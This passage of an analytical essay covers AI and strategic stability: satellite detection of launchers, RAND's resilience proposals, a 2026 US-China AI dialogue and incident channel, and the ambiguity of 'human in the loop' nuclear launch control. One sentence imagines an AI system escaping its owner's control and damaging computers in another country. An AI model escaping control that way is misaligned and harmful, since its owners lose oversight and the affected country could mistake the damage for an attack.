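Better detection can both help and harm deterrence. A government that can count its rival's mobile launchers is less likely to panic over an imaginary build-up. If it can also track each launcher continuously, it has much of the information needed to destroy them. Arms control agreements could require countries to show their launchers for counting at agreed times and let them hide the launchers afterwards, but agreements cannot erase the information satellites collect between counts.

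Two proposals from RAND put less weight on watching rivals and more on surviving surprises. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons, without trying to slow progress or counting on winning a race. Mazarr adds a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Spreading out and protecting data centres follows the same logic as the Gaither panel's advice to disperse American bombers, and would also help against accidents and terrorists. It would not protect nuclear submarines, so a country worried about its second-strike capability would need separate measures for those.

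### What governments have done

The United States and China took a first step in September 2026, when they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese statement used "AI". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

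ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that Xi stressed human control of AI, whereas Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. It also reported that their summit produced few breakthroughs.

Such a channel could help with false alarms. If an AI system escaped its owner's control and damaged computers in the other country, a quick explanation might keep officials from treating it as an attack. The channel would help much less with secret advances in weapons, because a government with a hidden advantage has no incident to report and good reason to keep quiet. The other side would also find it hard to check even an honest denial.

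The human control that Xi stressed matters most in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. But the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that nuclear powers have not agreed on what keeping a "human in the loop" means, or on how to hold anyone accountable for failing to do it. An officer with two minutes to approve a launch that a computer recommends is in the loop, but may not have time to discover that the attack warning behind it is false.
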